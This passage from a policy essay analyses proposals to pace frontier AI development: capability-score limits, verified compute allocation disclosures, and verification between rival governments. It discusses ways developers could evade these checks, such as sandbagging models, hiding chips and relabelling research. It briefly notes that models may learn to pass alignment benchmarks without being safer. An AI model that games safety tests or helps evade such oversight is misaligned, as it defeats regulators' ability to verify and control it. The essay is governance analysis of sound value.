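The resulting scores are too imprecise for a strict limit. On Epoch AI's public index, Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8, which is wider than the gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on Anthropic's version of the index. Anthropic's version gives Fable 5 a score of 169.9, more than seven points higher, even though both versions put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. Anthropic includes internal benchmarks and tests its own models with its best internal settings, which probably explains much of the difference. A treaty would have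 to specify the tests, the settings and the amount of reasoning allowed, and update all of them as methods for getting the most out of a model improved.

Timing is a bigger drawback, because by the time anyone can test a finished model, its developer can already use it for research or lose it to a thief. Testing models only at release would come even later. Anthropic's unreleased November model scored 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best model it had released. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that companies wait a set number of days after training before using a new frontier model for AI research. That would give evaluators time to test the model, but it would already be on the company's servers, where it could be stolen.

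Developers could also make a model look weak. Kaplan argues that this would hurt a company, which would have to damage its own product or lie to auditors. He is right about models that a company wants to sell. But weakening a model used only for internal research would not disappoint any customers, and a secret government project could show inspectors an older model and hide the better one.

Tests for dangerous behaviour are less reliable than tests of general ability. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made the models safer or just taught them to pass. She worries that people are planning to verify safety claims before anyone knows how to make those claims falsifiable.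 If the parties allowed progress to resume only after models passed such tests, they could be relying on very weak evidence of safety.

### Accounts of how companies use their chips

The AI Futures Project prefers to restrict the compute that goes into research. It calls its first step "verified compute allocation disclosure". In the version that Dean and Larsen published in November, the process works roughly like this:

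1. The company logs every job on its chips, including the chip-hours, the type of chip, who started the job, and the model, code or data it used. The log also links each job to any further jobs that it started.
2. It converts the chip-hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI classifiers and staff then sort the jobs by whether they improve AI capabilities, and estimate how many chips were idle.
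3. An outside auditor checks the records and looks for discrepancies.
4. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as not improving capabilities.

In their example, the company then moves most of its capabilities compute to other uses:

| Use | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
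| Capabilities research and training | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the output feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers otherwise | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows add up to the capabilities total, which falls from 66 to 20 per cent. For a company with 100,000 H100-equivalents, that frees 46,000. Of these, 32,000 go to customers, 7,000 to misuse classifiers and 7,000 to other research. The company can therefore earn more while it slows down, which makes this cut easier to accept than most.

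By the formula in the previous section, the cut would slow software progress by a factor of about 1.7. The cap therefore slows efficiency gains themselves, whereas loss limits and capability tests only measure the result. But it does not limit what a model can do, and because it is set as a share of the company's chips, it loosens as the company buys more. If the fleet grew 2.25-fold a year, the rate that *AI 2027* projected for the world's stock, 20 per cent of it would equal the original 66,000 chips after about a year and a half. Progress would still be slower than without the cap. Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they think is probably not long enough. They would use the year to set up a more durable arrangement, such as Plan A or MIRI's treaty.

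The hardest part is deciding which jobs count. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest robust definition would cover everything an AI company does, but leave no compute for safety research or customers. They prefer a narrower definition that counts doubtful cases as capabilities work and mostly ignores activities that use little compute. Ignoring those activities is reasonable when measuring total compute, but Barnett found that researchers had developed many important methods with very little compute, so a company could comply fully and still make similar discoveries.

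Companies could cheat by hiding chips, doing restricted work on someone else's machines, or relabelling capabilities research. Some of this might happen without deliberate deception, because managers under pressure would interpret every unclear case in their own favour. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic process would not withstand such pressure. They think additional auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if a company tried hard to cheat. Nobody has tested this on a real company, and they say they published quickly and aren't very confident in any particular detail.

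If the six-point error refers to a share of all the company's compute, it is small enough for pacing. A company that reported 20 per cent and actually used 26 would make software progress only about an eighth faster than it should. The same error is much too large for enforcing a ban on training runs. Six per cent of 100,000 H100s is 6,000 chips, which at the usual 40 per cent of peak performance could perform 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, enough for twenty runs of the size MIRI wants to ban.

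### Why other limits depend on the accounts

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost every proposal short of switching off the chips needs such disclosures, even if it never mentions compute. Without them, a company could comply with a rule on the chips auditors can see and break it on others. It could use unreported chips to train a model past a loss limit without anyone measuring the loss, to run a new model during Amodei's waiting period, or to run a model with a required safeguard turned off.

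Lifland is right that these limits need a complete inventory of chips and some evidence of what each large group is doing. It is less clear that they need the full classification. An auditor enforcing a loss limit has to rule out an undeclared pretraining run, but can do that without deciding whether a small experiment counts as safety research or capabilities research. Resident evaluators and employees willing to report violations could also fill some gaps in a company's records. Lifland himself says "necessary (or at least highly desirable)" about several of his cases, which is more accurate than "necessary" alone.

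His other argument for the full accounts concerns the overhang. Delaying training runs does little to stop new algorithms from accumulating in the meantime. Slowing that accumulation requires a limit on research compute, which auditors can enforce only if they know which jobs are research. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that moving chips to other work also creates an overhang, since a company could move them back. That overhang is less of a problem for an international agreement, because a spy can't copy 46,000 chips the way he could copy an algorithm.

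Efficiency gains still make these limits harder to enforce, because enforcement depends on compute accounts. Suppose a model at the agreed loss limit takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train. To train a second one secretly within 100 days, a company with 100,000 H100s would have to hide 29 per cent of its compute, which accounts with an error of 6 per cent would reveal. The compute needed to reach the same loss would fall within that error after about eight months at the middle rate of efficiency gain, or about 17 months at the low rate. A company with a million H100s could already hide the training run. The limit would not need revision, but auditors would need more accurate accounts every year to enforce it.

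### One government or two

All these proposals suit companies under one government better than rival states, because a government can demand records, punish false statements and protect employees who report false statements. Dean and Larsen suggest starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then moving the disclosures into financial reports or regulations with real penalties. Some of the groundwork exists, since Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to host outside evaluators. Loss limits would work in the same setting, because evaluators with access to the code could check both the loss measurement and the training behind it.

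*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying the rules to American companies first and extending them abroad later. It argues that this would slow China as well, since Chinese developers would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. That is plausible, but Chinese models trail by only about seven months on average, and China's research would continue. If Chinese research slowed much less than American research, a year's delay could erase the American lead.

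Between rival states, tests of published models are the easiest to arrange because anyone can run them without the other side's permission, but these tests don't cover secret models. Compliance with a loss limit could in principle be checked for a secret model. One government could bring its pretrained model to a sealed room, the other could supply a text the model had never seen, and only the verdict would leave the room. This would protect the model's secrets, but it wouldn't show that the first government had no better model elsewhere. To believe that, the second government would still need an accounting of the first one's chips.

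Detailed allocation accounts are the least suitable for rivals, since auditors would have to examine code, datasets and records of employees' work. Few governments would show these to an adversary unless they accepted the total research transparency of Plan A. A simpler version might work if the parties agreed to use a certain share of their chips only to serve customers, and inspectors monitored the network cables and power supply. Reinforcement learning would be a problem, because much of it consists of a model generating answers, as it does when serving customers. Inspectors would have to check that those answers were never used for training.

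The tools for such checks aren't ready. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. The parties could turn the data centres back on once they had better tools. Lifland exempts a shutdown from his claim about accounts. Inspectors could enforce a shutdown at declared sites without measuring loss, testing models or classifying anyone's research.
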